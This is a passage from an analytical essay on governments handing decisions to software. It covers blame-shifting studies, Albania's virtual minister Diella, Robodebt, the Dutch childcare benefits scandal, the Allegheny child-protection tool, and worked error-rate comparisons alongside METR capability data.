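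The decisions remained political despite the numbers. The blog post *book review trust in numbers* (2024) explains that a project's benefits had to exceed its costs, giving a ratio above 1.0, but people argued over how to measure the benefits and classify the costs, and the assessments changed under political pressure. Suppose a dam has a ratio of 0.9. If its supporters persuade the engineers to count the pleasure of boating on the new lake, the ratio might rise to 1.1 without any change to the dam. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* adds that the Army Corps of Engineers had to protect its reputation for impartial science while respecting the habits of Congress.

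An algorithm can protect distrusted officials in the same way. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that supporters of predictive policing in the United States presented it as an answer to racial discrimination by officers. A police chief accused of sending patrols to Black neighbourhoods out of prejudice can point to a computer-generated map, even if the software was trained on records of those same patrols.

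Porter's argument also suggests that political distrust could lead to more algorithmic government if it makes officials look for a defence, even if distrustful citizens never asked for it. König found that distrustful Germans were not much keener than others on replacing politicians with AI.

An algorithm can be harder to check than the Corps's calculations were. A railway's experts could redo the engineers' sums and dispute them line by line. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) point out in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that agencies today often lack the money to build their own systems and buy them from private firms. Intellectual property rules can then keep the data and the model secret. A score from such a system may look objective, but the official who relied on it may be unable to explain it when someone challenges it.

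### Passing on the blame

A system that protects officials from suspicion may also protect them from blame when something goes wrong. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood divides blame into two beliefs, that somebody could have avoided a harm and that a particular person or body is responsible for it. Officials can try to change either belief, and Hood groups their methods into three types. Presentational strategies include making excuses or changing the subject. Agency strategies move formal responsibility to someone else, such as a contractor. Policy strategies choose ways of working that attract less blame, such as following a protocol instead of using judgment. Buying an algorithm can be both an agency strategy and a policy strategy, because it brings in an outside supplier and gives staff a rule to follow.

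Ozer and colleagues cite a 2023 study of bail decisions in Kentucky by Alex Albright, who found that in borderline cases a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely. Albright thinks judges expect to be blamed less if a defendant they release commits a crime when the algorithm recommended leniency. Judges may also follow the recommendation because they find it informative.

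To test whether the public excuses such a judge, Ozer and colleagues gave about 2,800 Americans a story in which a judge puts a repeat drunk driver on probation and the driver then kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

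Neither experiment showed that following the algorithm's advice reduced blame for the judge. In the first, blame was about 0.09 higher when the judge had followed the advice than when the judge had decided alone, and about 0.06 higher when the judge had ignored a recommendation of prison. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. The increases in blame for the judge were small, and they were no longer statistically significant in the second experiment, which had 1,423 participants.

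The second experiment offers a possible reason. People who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and those who thought so blamed the judge more. Some participants commented that judges "hold the office". But people who trusted experts were harsher than others on a judge who overruled the algorithm, so an official facing a public full of such people would have some reason to follow it.

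*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could give a task that affected somebody else to a person or a machine. When the task went badly, those who had chosen a machine received significantly less punishment. Participants don't seem to have expected this, since they were not significantly more likely to choose the machine.

The results are compatible, because the judge took advice and still made the decision, whereas the people in the laboratory gave the task away. The studies also made different comparisons. People may forgive a machine's failure more easily than a human deputy's, but still not forgive a judge who keeps the final say. If this is also true of government, it creates a bad incentive, because an official who wants to avoid blame would do better to let the software decide alone than to check its work. However, nobody in the laboratory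 held public office, and voters may expect more of people who do.

Officials may not avoid much blame by buying the system from a company. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which combines three studies of harm caused by algorithms, found that people put a lot of blame on both the developers and the users of a system. A welfare agency that bought faulty software would count as a user, so it would share the blame with the supplier.

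Even so, officials may adopt algorithms because they believe doing so will protect them from blame. They may also worry less about public opinion than about a court, an inquiry or their own superiors, who might accept "I followed the approved system" more readily than the participants in these experiments did. Ozer and colleagues quote a magazine report in which a school therapist said he would be unlikely to go against an AI's judgment that a student might be suicidal, because he could be liable if he were wrong.

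### When the score contradicts the file

If officials follow algorithms because they trust machines too much or want protection from blame, they should follow them even when other evidence contradicts them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined they sat on a school board and had to choose which of three new teachers would lose her job after a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance.

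The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had, and told everyone that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. They made the scores conflict with the written evaluations. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, always had a good or mixed evaluation, and the teacher with the poor evaluation had a better score. A participant who dismissed the teacher with the 4 was therefore relying on the score over the written evaluation.

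| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens followed the algorithm and the human consultants almost equally often. Civil servants, who made up the third sample, followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. This contradicts the idea that people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. Logg, Minson and Moore did find algorithm appreciation with numerical estimates, but people in their studies were adjusting a guess of their own. The Dutch participants could weigh the score against a colleague's written opinion, and about four in five or more dismissed the teacher whom that colleague had criticised.

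The timing probably explains some of the civil servants' caution. In January 2021 the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which tax officials, using an algorithm that took account of nationality, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. When the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of the civil servants mentioned the case. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that could be chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the result was a reaction to the scandal rather than a deeper distrust of machines.

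These experiments don't rule out automation bias in a real office. Researchers have mostly found it in aviation and health care, where people use the same dependable equipment every day and come to trust it. The school board members saw the score once, had no other cases waiting and could see the contrary evidence next to it. An official with sixty files to clear by evening might not open the written evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well.

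The researchers also tested selective adherence, which means following advice when it matches a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname in one version and a common Moroccan one, El Amrani, in the other. They counted only participants of Dutch descent. In the second experiment, 12.3 per cent dismissed the teacher because of her score when she had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one.

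This evidence of discrimination is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant only on a less demanding test, which the researchers used because they had predicted its direction, and it was not significant even on that test when they excluded people who had misread the task. They also expected an algorithm to worsen discrimination by making prejudice look neutral, but found no sign of this. The gap was 1 point with the algorithm's score and nearly 7 with the consultants', although the difference between those gaps could be due to chance.

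Civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the low-scoring teacher less often when she had the Moroccan name (5.0 per cent) than when she had a Dutch one (8.3 per cent). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. A less likely explanation, in their view, is that respondents wanted to look unprejudiced because they were answering a panel with links to the government.

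Real judges have shown a similar pattern to the citizens in the second experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson of Kentucky, which made risk scores compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. Judges released more defendants at first, but within a few years the increase had almost disappeared. Judges could still overrule the scores, and they were more likely to overrule a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

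## What happened when governments put software in the place of officials?

Several governments and political parties have presented an AI as a minister, a leader or a lawmaker. These announcements made news around the world, but in each case people kept nearly all the power. Software has taken over far more of officials' work in routine administration, where it had no title and the people it affected often didn't know how it worked. In Australia and the Netherlands, such systems helped produce demands that many thousands of people repay money they didn't owe.

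### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented a new cabinet that included an AI called Diella. It was to be responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, which has a long history of corruption in Albania. Rama promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible, and every public fund 100% transparent" (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

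Rama reasoned like people who want a judge with nothing to gain. "We are a country where we are all related," he told the New York Times, in an article reprinted in Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption*. An official choosing between two builders may well be related to one of them, a conflict of interest that a computer program wouldn't have. Rama also pointed out that Diella needs no pay and has no personal interests, according to McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*.

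Albanian law did not provide for such a minister. On 12 September President Bajram Begaj issued a decree appointing Rama prime minister, and Article 2 made him responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, as AI World reports. Three days later Begaj approved a 16-member cabinet that did not include Diella, according to the German broadcaster DW. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* describes the decrees as creating a virtual ministry, but DW's account fits the wording of Article 2 better.

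The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj argues in VoxNews' *What happens to responsibility when power has no human face?* that the constitution allows only a natural person to be a minister, because a minister has to answer to citizens. The opposition leader Sali Berisha said his party would take the decree to the Constitutional Court (Periskopi, *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*). Other opposition members banged on their desks when the government played an address by Diella's avatar in parliament, and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes.

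Diella's title put it at the highest of the five levels of delegation, but its work was below the lowest, since it did not even advise on tenders. It had started in January 2025 as a chatbot that guided people through applications on e-Albania, the state's online portal. That work may have helped, since applying online replaced an old system of bribes for documents and appointments, according to the New York Times article. But people no longer had to pay those bribes because they no longer had to meet an official, and making the chatbot a minister did not change that.

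In February 2026, five months after the appointment, Shehu reported that Diella was still technically a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told her there was no public evidence that it had begun making decisions by itself. Diella nonetheless won an award for government innovation that month at a summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries. By August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

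### What Rama changed in November 2026

In November 2026, Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, according to *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026), a report for Albania's public broadcaster. Gjoni is supposed to join Diella in handling procurement. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes Rama as saying that, contrary to what the government first said, the process "will not be closed off on Diella's screen". Companies that lose a tender will be able to check every page of it by hand.

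This makes decisions much easier to contest. A losing bidder who suspects favouritism can look for evidence, which she couldn't do if the government only told her that an incorruptible machine had chosen someone else. But it also makes the original promise less distinctive, because if people have to be able to check the machine's work, the honesty of a tender depends partly on whether those people are competent and independent.

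The new plans also give the AI a smaller role. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* says that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella manages a virtual file for each business so that companies don't have to collect the same papers for every bid. These tasks belong to the two lowest levels of delegation, advising and drafting. Even these may not start soon. The economy minister sets a target of autumn of the following year for bringing AI into procurement in an undated notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

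In a video presenting the reform, Diella's avatar claimed more than 3 million interactions and more than 160,000 documents issued, and described procurement as a new task (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Those figures show that many people use the chatbot, but they don't measure corruption in tenders. Fourteen months after Rama's promise, there was no public record of Diella deciding a tender.

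### Who controlled Diella

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with Microsoft and reports directly to Rama, according to Anliker, a journalist for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. AKSHI also runs the state's databases and handles many of its technology purchases. In December 2025, anti-corruption investigators took action against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director (Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025)), and a court put senior officials under house arrest.

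Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some paid in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors had charged the two leaders but that none of the accused had been indicted by August 2026. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

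The accusations may be false, and they don't show that anyone tampered with Diella, but they illustrate why a program's lack of relatives is not enough to prevent corruption. Someone has to write the criteria for a good bid, choose the data and decide who may change the software, and a corrupt official in that position could favour a company without ever meeting it. European Western Balkans (2025) goes further, warning that patronage networks could work even better behind a façade of innovation, because no independent watchdog examines how the AI operates.

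There is still a reasonable case for the experiment. Andi Hoxhaj, a corruption expert at King's College London quoted in the McGill International Review, thinks Diella would be worth exploring if it could help reduce corruption. Standard criteria and a permanent record of each step would make some favours harder to hide. But an auditor could use that record even if the state didn't call the software a minister.

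Diella has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who is suing for €1 million. She claims she agreed to lend them to the chatbot for a year, not to a minister. The government rejects the claim. Bisha told Shehu that she had sometimes worried about what her double would say in parliament, using words other people had written.

### A party leader in Japan and a legal drafter in the Gulf

Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party, went further than Albania in one respect by giving an AI its top position. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor who came second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, founded the party in January 2025. He resigned after it failed to win a seat in either the Tokyo assembly or the upper house of parliament that year, and in September the party announced that an AI would replace him.

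Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student researching AI, won the leadership contest. He became the AI's assistant and remained the party's formal representative. He said the AI would not tell members what to do politically but would make decisions such as how to distribute the party's resources, and he had not yet decided how this would work. Because the party already let its members choose their own policies, its leader had less power than most party leaders. The party had no seats in either body, so neither Okumura nor the AI could vote on laws there.

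In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to draft laws, compare existing ones with court rulings and public services, and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Two months later it announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as a non-voting advisory member from January 2026.

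The AI advises and drafts, while the country's rulers and ministers decide what becomes law. The 70 per cent figure is a forecast about the speed of lawmaking, not the quality of the laws. Unlike in Albania and Japan, hereditary rulers in the Emirates, rather than voters, ultimately choose the government, so AI there is not taking power from elected politicians. It might help unelected ones use their power more quickly.

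### AI candidates and their votes

A few people have asked voters to put an AI in office. In 2018, posters for the mayoral election in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, showed a robot with a woman's face. The candidate was a man, Michihito Matsuda, who promised to let an AI make the important decisions. Wendland (2022) recounts in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?* that people in various countries told journalists they would vote for an AI because it would be more neutral, be less prone to corruption and need no pension. He adds that Matsuda had his own political agenda.

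Two later candidates made similar promises.

| Candidate | Election | Person behind the AI | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI mayor" | Mayor of Tama, Japan, April 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | 4,013 (9%) |
| AI Steve | British parliament, Brighton Pavilion, July 2024 | Steve Endacott, a businessman | 179 (0.3%) |
| VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, primary, August 2024 | Victor Miller, a library worker | 327 (3%) |

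Matsuda came third, but only three candidates stood. Endacott planned to sit in parliament and vote according to opinions that the AI had collected from local people. Miller built a chatbot called VIC with OpenAI's technology and promised to follow its decisions. OpenAI cut off his access during the campaign because its rules did not allow that use. If Miller had won, a private company could therefore have removed the mayor's decision-maker at any time, a power that no voter in Cheyenne had.

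Denmark's Synthetic Party, which an artists' collective founded in 2022 with a chatbot as its leader, did not collect enough signatures to appear on the ballot. None of these results reliably shows how many people want an AI in office, because little-known candidates usually do badly and a voter who liked the idea could still doubt the person who would have to carry it out. But the votes are far below the support that yes-or-no polls have found for replacing politicians.

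AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* distinguishes Diella from these candidates because its job was never to propose policies or find out what voters want. Procurement is administrative work, and software that selects bids could have large effects without a new political theory behind it. Governments had already tried this kind of delegation with welfare payments.

### Robodebt

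In 2015 the Australian government set out to recover more overpaid welfare benefits, expecting to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Its welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with the annual figures employers had sent to the tax office. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for payslips. From 2016 software did most of this work, and Australians soon called the scheme Robodebt.

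Benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered a whole year, so the software spread the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, draws benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the fortnights when she earned nothing. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$50, so she appears to have been overpaid A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of A$5,850 that she does not owe.

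Averaging also makes her earnings look lower in the months she worked, but she drew no benefits then, so this doesn't reduce the debt. The method is accurate only for people whose income is steady all year, and many people need benefits because they move in and out of work.

The agency wrote to people and asked them to explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips, sometimes several years old, the agency could use the average. In terms of the five levels, the software decided subject to review, but the reviewer was the person who supposedly owed the money. The agency had checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year before the change and was now sending about 20,000 letters a week, so its staff could not have examined each one.

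In June 2021 the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action. Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had to refund the A$751 million that about 381,000 of them had paid. It also paid A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

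### Why the warnings did not stop it

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt claims gave evidence to the inquiry.

The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not be lawful without new legislation. The 2015 cabinet proposal left out this advice, and officials misled the national ombudsman's office about it when he investigated in 2017. The commission also criticised former ministers, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. He rejected its findings about him.

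People who appealed sometimes won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard such cases, ruled several times that an average did not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal his decisions, so no higher court considered the question, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level. People could therefore get their own debts cancelled while the agency kept sending the same letter to others. The government did not concede that averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a local government employee.

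Robodebt's software applied a simple rule and did not learn from data, as modern AI does. A clerk could have done the same division by hand. Its failure is therefore not evidence that today's AI systems would make the same mistake. A system trained on enough payslips might even have flagged that the woman in the example had stopped working in June.

The case still shows that an institution can defer to a system that is neither clever nor mysterious. Anyone who looked at the woman's file could have seen the error, but the agency treated the calculation as correct until she disproved it, and its savings targets gave managers a reason not to change this. Deference is only part of the explanation, though. Some senior officials had heard that the method was unlawful, and better software would not have made them more willing to listen.

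### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration used a learning system to check applications for childcare benefit, although a harsh law probably caused more of the damage. The benefit covered part of the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay the rest. After a much-publicised fraud by a gang in 2013, politicians demanded tougher checks. The system learned from past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores.

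*Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an Amnesty International report, explains that these officials did not know why the model had given an application a high score, only that the score marked it as suspicious. This made a fair check harder. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

Someone with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport counts as a Dutch citizen, so that factor alone would not have raised her score. But in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax administration had kept records of dual nationals' second nationalities long after it should have deleted them. About 1.4 million people were still in these records in 2018. Staff also used nationality to look for organised fraud. After a report about some applicants of Ghanaian nationality, for example, they searched for everyone else with that nationality. The authority ruled that these practices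 were unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the administration €2.75 million.

A high score only started an investigation, and the decision that followed ruined families. Suppose a parent received €10,000 in a year and should have paid €1,000 of the childcare costs herself, but could prove she had paid only €800. The administration read the law to mean that she had no right to any of the benefit, so it reclaimed the full €10,000 rather than the few hundred euros at most that one might expect. If it also decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it could refuse her an ordinary payment plan.

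Officials, politicians and judges all had chances to stop this. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax administration, wrote in a 2017 memo that the administration had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. Parents who appealed often could not see their whole file. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. The court later admitted that it had kept to this reading for too long.

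*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the December 2020 report of a parliamentary inquiry, blamed all of these institutions, including parliament, which had passed a law that left so little room for individual circumstances. The government resigned the next month. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The judges deferred to their reading of the law and to the administration's account of the facts, and nothing suggests that the use of a computer influenced them. Replacing the risk model with random checks would have spread the harm more evenly across nationalities, but a parent who could not account for €200 would still have lost everything. This limits what the scandal can show about AI. The scandal can also be used to argue against human judgment, since elected politicians wrote the law, and human officials and judges applied it without mercy.

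### A child protection hotline that improved

Software has also helped officials make better decisions. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a telephone line for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff have to decide quickly whether to send an investigator. Each visit frightens a family, but failing to make one can leave a child in danger. The county holds years of records on many of these families, more than anyone could read during a call.

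In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses those records to estimate how likely a court is to remove the child from home within two years. It shows the estimate as a score from 1 to 20. Staff and their supervisors still decide. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, but a supervisor can overrule this.

The county commissioned an independent evaluation from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University, who published it in 2019. They compared decisions before and after the county started using the tool and found that staff became better at identifying children who needed further help, without investigating a larger share of the reports. The gap between how often the county opened cases for Black and white children also narrowed. The improvement was moderate and faded somewhat over time, and decisions not to investigate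 may have become slightly less accurate.

No better measure was readily available, so the evaluation judged accuracy partly by whether the agency later opened a case or received another report about the child. This is weaker evidence than knowing what happened at home, because the agency has more opportunities to find something when it is investigating a family. It is still much more evidence than Albania has published about Diella.

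The staff's freedom to disagree with the tool seems to have been important. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied this period in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, which is the opposite of automation bias. The staff could not see which scores were wrong, but they had other information, including what the caller had just told them.

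*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) estimated that if the county had followed the scores automatically, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. At least by this measure, the tool worked better as an adviser than it would have as the decision-maker.

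Parents gained less from this arrangement than the staff did. A screener who doubts a score can take it to her supervisor, but the county does not tell families their scores, so a mother who thinks the records behind her score are wrong has no practical way to challenge it.

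## Is it enough that an AI makes fewer mistakes than politicians?

The Allegheny tool advises people who can overrule it. Some supporters of algorithmic government would go further and let software decide now, before anyone has shown that it is reliable. They can argue that AI only needs to do better than the politicians and officials it replaces, and that people suffer while governments wait. They can add that engineers will correct faulty software more easily than anyone can correct a person, and that humans can always take back the power to decide.

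### Doing better than the people it replaces

Voters can't choose a perfect government, so it seems unreasonable to reject an AI for making mistakes if ministers and officials make more. Patients accept a medicine with side effects for the same reason when the alternative is worse.

Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 cases a year and its caseworkers get 6 per cent (6,000) wrong. Their errors are independent, meaning that a colleague who looks at a file one caseworker got wrong is no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. An AI system gets 4 per cent (4,000) wrong, so it is better on average.

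But suppose that 3,000 of the system's errors fall on one group of 5,000 people, such as seasonal workers whose pay records it misreads. It gets 60 per cent of their cases wrong and only about 1 per cent of everyone else's. Caseworkers would have made about 300 mistakes in this group, so the system makes ten times as many there, even though it prevents 2,000 errors overall. The office can't decide whether that is a fair exchange just by measuring errors more accurately.

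Appeals can reverse the comparison. Suppose every error harms the applicant, and everyone whose case went wrong appeals. A second caseworker who looks afresh at the 6,000 files the caseworkers got wrong will get 6 per cent of them wrong, leaving 360 errors. But if the office handles appeals against the system's decisions by rerunning it on the same data, the answers will be the same and all 4,000 of its errors will remain, about eleven times as many as with the caseworkers.

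The problem arises because the same judge decides both a case and its appeal, which an office can avoid. If a caseworker decides appeals against the system without relying on its answer, only 240 errors remain, the best result. If she accepts the system's answer in half the cases, 2,120 remain.

| Who decides first | Errors at first | Who decides the appeal | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | 6,000 | A second caseworker | 360 |
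| AI system | 4,000 | The same system | 4,000 |
| AI system | 4,000 | A caseworker who accepts its answer half the time | 2,120 |
| AI system | 4,000 | A caseworker who decides afresh | 240 |

Real offices differ from this example, and some of the differences favour the software. Many people, for instance, don't appeal. If only one in ten did, the caseworkers' errors would fall to about 5,400, and the software would still make fewer errors even if appeals against it corrected nothing. With these error rates, caseworkers with a proper appeal do better than software without one only if more than about 35 per cent of people appeal.

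Caseworkers' errors are not fully independent either, because they share training, guidance and prejudices. If 2,000 of their 6,000 errors came from a bad instruction that everyone followed, a second caseworker would repeat all 2,000, and about 2,160 errors would remain. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the highest court shared the tax administration's harsh reading of the law for years, so human judges did not help much. A confusing file is also likely to confuse the second person who reads it. The advantage of human review therefore depends on the reviewer having different information from the first decision-maker, or a different way of reaching an answer.

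In an election, voters can replace a government with its opponents, who will probably make different mistakes, and cities that try different housing policies can learn from each other. If every ministry and council relied on the same AI model, they could all make the same mistake at once. Summerfield and colleagues similarly warn that even a weak political bias in a chatbot could have a large effect on voters because so many people use it.

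### When nobody can count the mistakes

A benefit case has a right answer because parliament has already made the rules. When politicians make the rules, for example by deciding whether to raise carers' payments or pensions, there is often no agreed error rate that an AI could beat.

Supporters of AI might reply that nearly everyone counts a famine, a banking collapse or a lost war as a failure, and that a government which avoided these would be better by any standard. This is a fair point, and parts of it are testable. For example, a finance ministry could compare an AI's inflation forecasts with its own for several years before relying on the AI's.

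The worst failures, though, are too rare to test in the same way. A country may go twenty years without a banking crisis through luck, whoever is in charge. Reducing one risk also usually makes something else worse. Strict limits on bank lending may prevent a crisis but make it harder for young families to buy a home, and people who agree on the size of both effects can still disagree about which matters more.

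### How reliable AI systems were in late 2026

Nobody has measured how often current AI systems would govern badly. The best-known measure of how much they can do by themselves comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and it covers technical tasks, mainly in software. METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve for each AI system that predicts its chance of success from that time. The system's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

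Time horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR later put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements at this level are noisy (fasterplease, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). Its margin of uncertainty for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, partly because it had few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks it used in January take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

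A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. METR estimated that Mythos Preview completes tasks of about three hours 80 per cent of the time, but a public office could hardly accept failure in one case out of five either. Models do better on shorter tasks, and many benefit claims take a caseworker less than three hours, so an AI would not necessarily get a fifth of claims wrong. Still, the headline figure depends heavily on the success rate used to calculate it.

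The tasks also leave out much of what makes government difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own researchers, who acknowledged that a computer scores every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. A finance minister has to deal with banks, trade unions and opponents who react to whatever she does, and some of her mistakes cannot be undone.

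Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no use for predicting whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. That may be too harsh. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people longer are generally harder for AI too, except that tasks of roughly 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon does measure something real about technical tasks, but equal increases in it don't always reflect equal gains in ability.

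*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer results in November, after METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

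One explanation is how developers train these models. They can reward a model automatically when its code runs or its proof is correct, but this is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Political decisions usually have both problems. A pension reform may take thirty years to show its effects, and people will still disagree about whether it worked.

Evidence from real work is less impressive than the time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help.

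| Kind of research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

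Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data like these, that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do and that the gap is growing. He is probably right about the gap, although he had little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. But the success rate for the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so an argument against AI government that relied only on present error rates might soon be outdated.

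### The cost of waiting

If AI is improving this fast, a government could wait until it is reliable, but waiting also harms people. Some of the Americans who die before they get a decision on disability benefits might have received one in time if software had handled the easy cases. In the invented office, the caseworkers make 2,000 more wrong first decisions each year than the system would.

This assumes that the office already knows the system's error rate. Suppose the office thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the system will get 4 per cent of cases wrong, and a 20 per cent chance that it will get 20 per cent wrong because real applicants differ from those in the tests. The system would probably make fewer errors than the caseworkers. But adopting it for everyone at once would still be a mistake, because the office should expect 7,200 errors in the first year, compared with 6,000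 from the caseworkers.

A one-year trial on 5,000 cases would reduce the risk. If the system is good, the other applicants face 1,900 errors during the trial that it would have avoided, but if it is bad, the trial spares them 13,300. With these numbers, the trial is the better choice if the chance of a bad system is more than one in eight. Below that, delay can be expected to cause more errors than it prevents, and officials who keep asking for more tests are harming people. The calculation assumes that nobody would notice a bad system for a year. This is plausible, since Robodebt ran for longer than that before the government admitted that its method was unlawful.

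The office could also let the system approve clear cases immediately and send every possible refusal to a caseworker. Applicants would still get most of the benefit of faster decisions, and the system's mistakes would cost the state money instead of leaving someone without an income, provided the state didn't demand the money back later. Helping the people harmed by delay rarely requires giving software the final say on every decision.

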